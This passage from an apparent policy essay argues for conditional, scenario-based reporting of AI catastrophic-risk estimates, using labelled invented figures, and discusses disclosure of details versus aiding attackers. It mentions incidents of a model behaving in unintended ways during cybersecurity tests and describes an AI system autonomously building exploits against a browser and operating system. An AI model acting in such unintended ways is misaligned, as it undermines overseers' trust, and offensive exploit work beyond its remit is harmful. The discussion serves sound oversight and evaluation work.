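Anthropic wrote that catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons is "low but not negligible" with Mythos 5.1's safeguards in place. The safeguards are the only condition it stated, but it released the model in two forms with different safeguards, Mythos 5.1 for approved users and Fable 5.1 for the public. Anthropic didn't separate the risk for these two groups, specify a time period, or quantify "low".

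A conditional version might read as follows. The numbers are invented and are not Anthropic's estimates.

> If the filters block nine in ten dangerous requests and nobody steals the model, public access raises the yearly chance that people with basic technical training kill more than 1,000 people with a known chemical or biological weapon from 0.10% to between 0.11% and 0.20%. If the filters block only half of such requests, the top of that range rises to 0.60%. The estimate excludes states and approved users of the less restricted version.

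The 0.60% figure is based on the assumption that the added risk is proportional to the share of requests that get through. At a 90% blocking rate, a tenth of requests get through and add at most 0.10 points. At 50%, five times as many get through and add at most 0.50 points. A regulator can see from this comparison that the filters need independent testing, but could not see it from the phrase "low but not negligible".

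A developer may reasonably object that nobody can estimate such small probabilities. It can keep the word "low" and still state the conditions, since most of them need no numbers. For example, it can name the excluded users in one sentence.

Labels such as "low" can also hide the difference between the size of a risk and uncertainty about it. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from models behaving in unintended ways from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Readers can't tell from the new label whether Anthropic's best guess rose or only the top of its range. A higher best guess would call for a safer model or stronger safeguards, whereas more research might bring the top of the range back down.

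### Whether detail helps attackers

Publishing a detailed scenario could give an attacker ideas, and listing the choices that would reverse the conclusion could show where defences are weakest. This risk is serious in biology, where naming the hardest step and a way round it might help someone more than the model would. But most items in the reporting table, such as the baseline, the measure of harm and the fact that a trial used novices, reveal very little that an attacker could use.

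OpenAI's account of Astra's hacking tests shows how much a developer can publish safely. Astra attacked a browser and the core of an operating system, with access to their source code, the internet and up to 64 helper agents. Human experts supervised for safety but gave no advice. Astra's first working attack on the browser took 29 hours, but experts later found that the tested version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. OpenAI withheld the products' names, their detailed configurations and the workings of the attacks, because some systems might still be vulnerable.

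Readers therefore know a good deal about the attacker's resources, but keeping the configurations secret makes results harder to compare. OpenAI concluded that Astra met its "Critical" threshold, which refers to attacks on "hardened" systems. Irregular, a security company that also tested the model, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two used different tests and may mean different things by "hardened", which outsiders can't check without the configurations.

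A developer can publish the general scenario and give the details to a regulator or independent reviewers, who can then state publicly whether the withheld material would change the conclusion. If the details describe software flaws, the developer can release them once the software's makers have fixed the flaws. Biological threats have no equivalent of a software update, so some details about them may have to stay secret indefinitely. Independent review is more important in those cases because the public has no other way to check the claim.

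### Whether anyone can use many conditional results

An official who has to approve or block a release may have no use for dozens of conditional estimates, because one rating is easier to act on. With so many estimates, a developer could also hide an alarming result among reassuring ones. These are mostly problems of presentation, and an analyst can address them by putting only the results that affect the decision on the first page.

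A report for the regulator with a $10 million limit can summarize the eight results from the earlier comparison of targets, access and baselines in two sentences: "Added damage stays below the limit if only vetted users have access, or if attackers target small firms. If the public has access and attackers target hospitals, added damage exceeds the limit when measured against a search engine, and may exceed it when measured against last year's AI model." The full table can go in an appendix.

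A report can also give a simple rating and explain what the rating depends on. OpenAI treats Astra as High now and says which kind of study might change that. Staff can then add safeguards without waiting for the study, and researchers know what to test next.

It is harder to stop a developer from choosing which conditions to put on the first page after it has seen the results. A regulator can limit this by setting the threshold and the list of required scenarios before testing starts, and by asking for an explanation of any later change. The list could still omit an important scenario, but the developer could not quietly remove one because the result was inconvenient.
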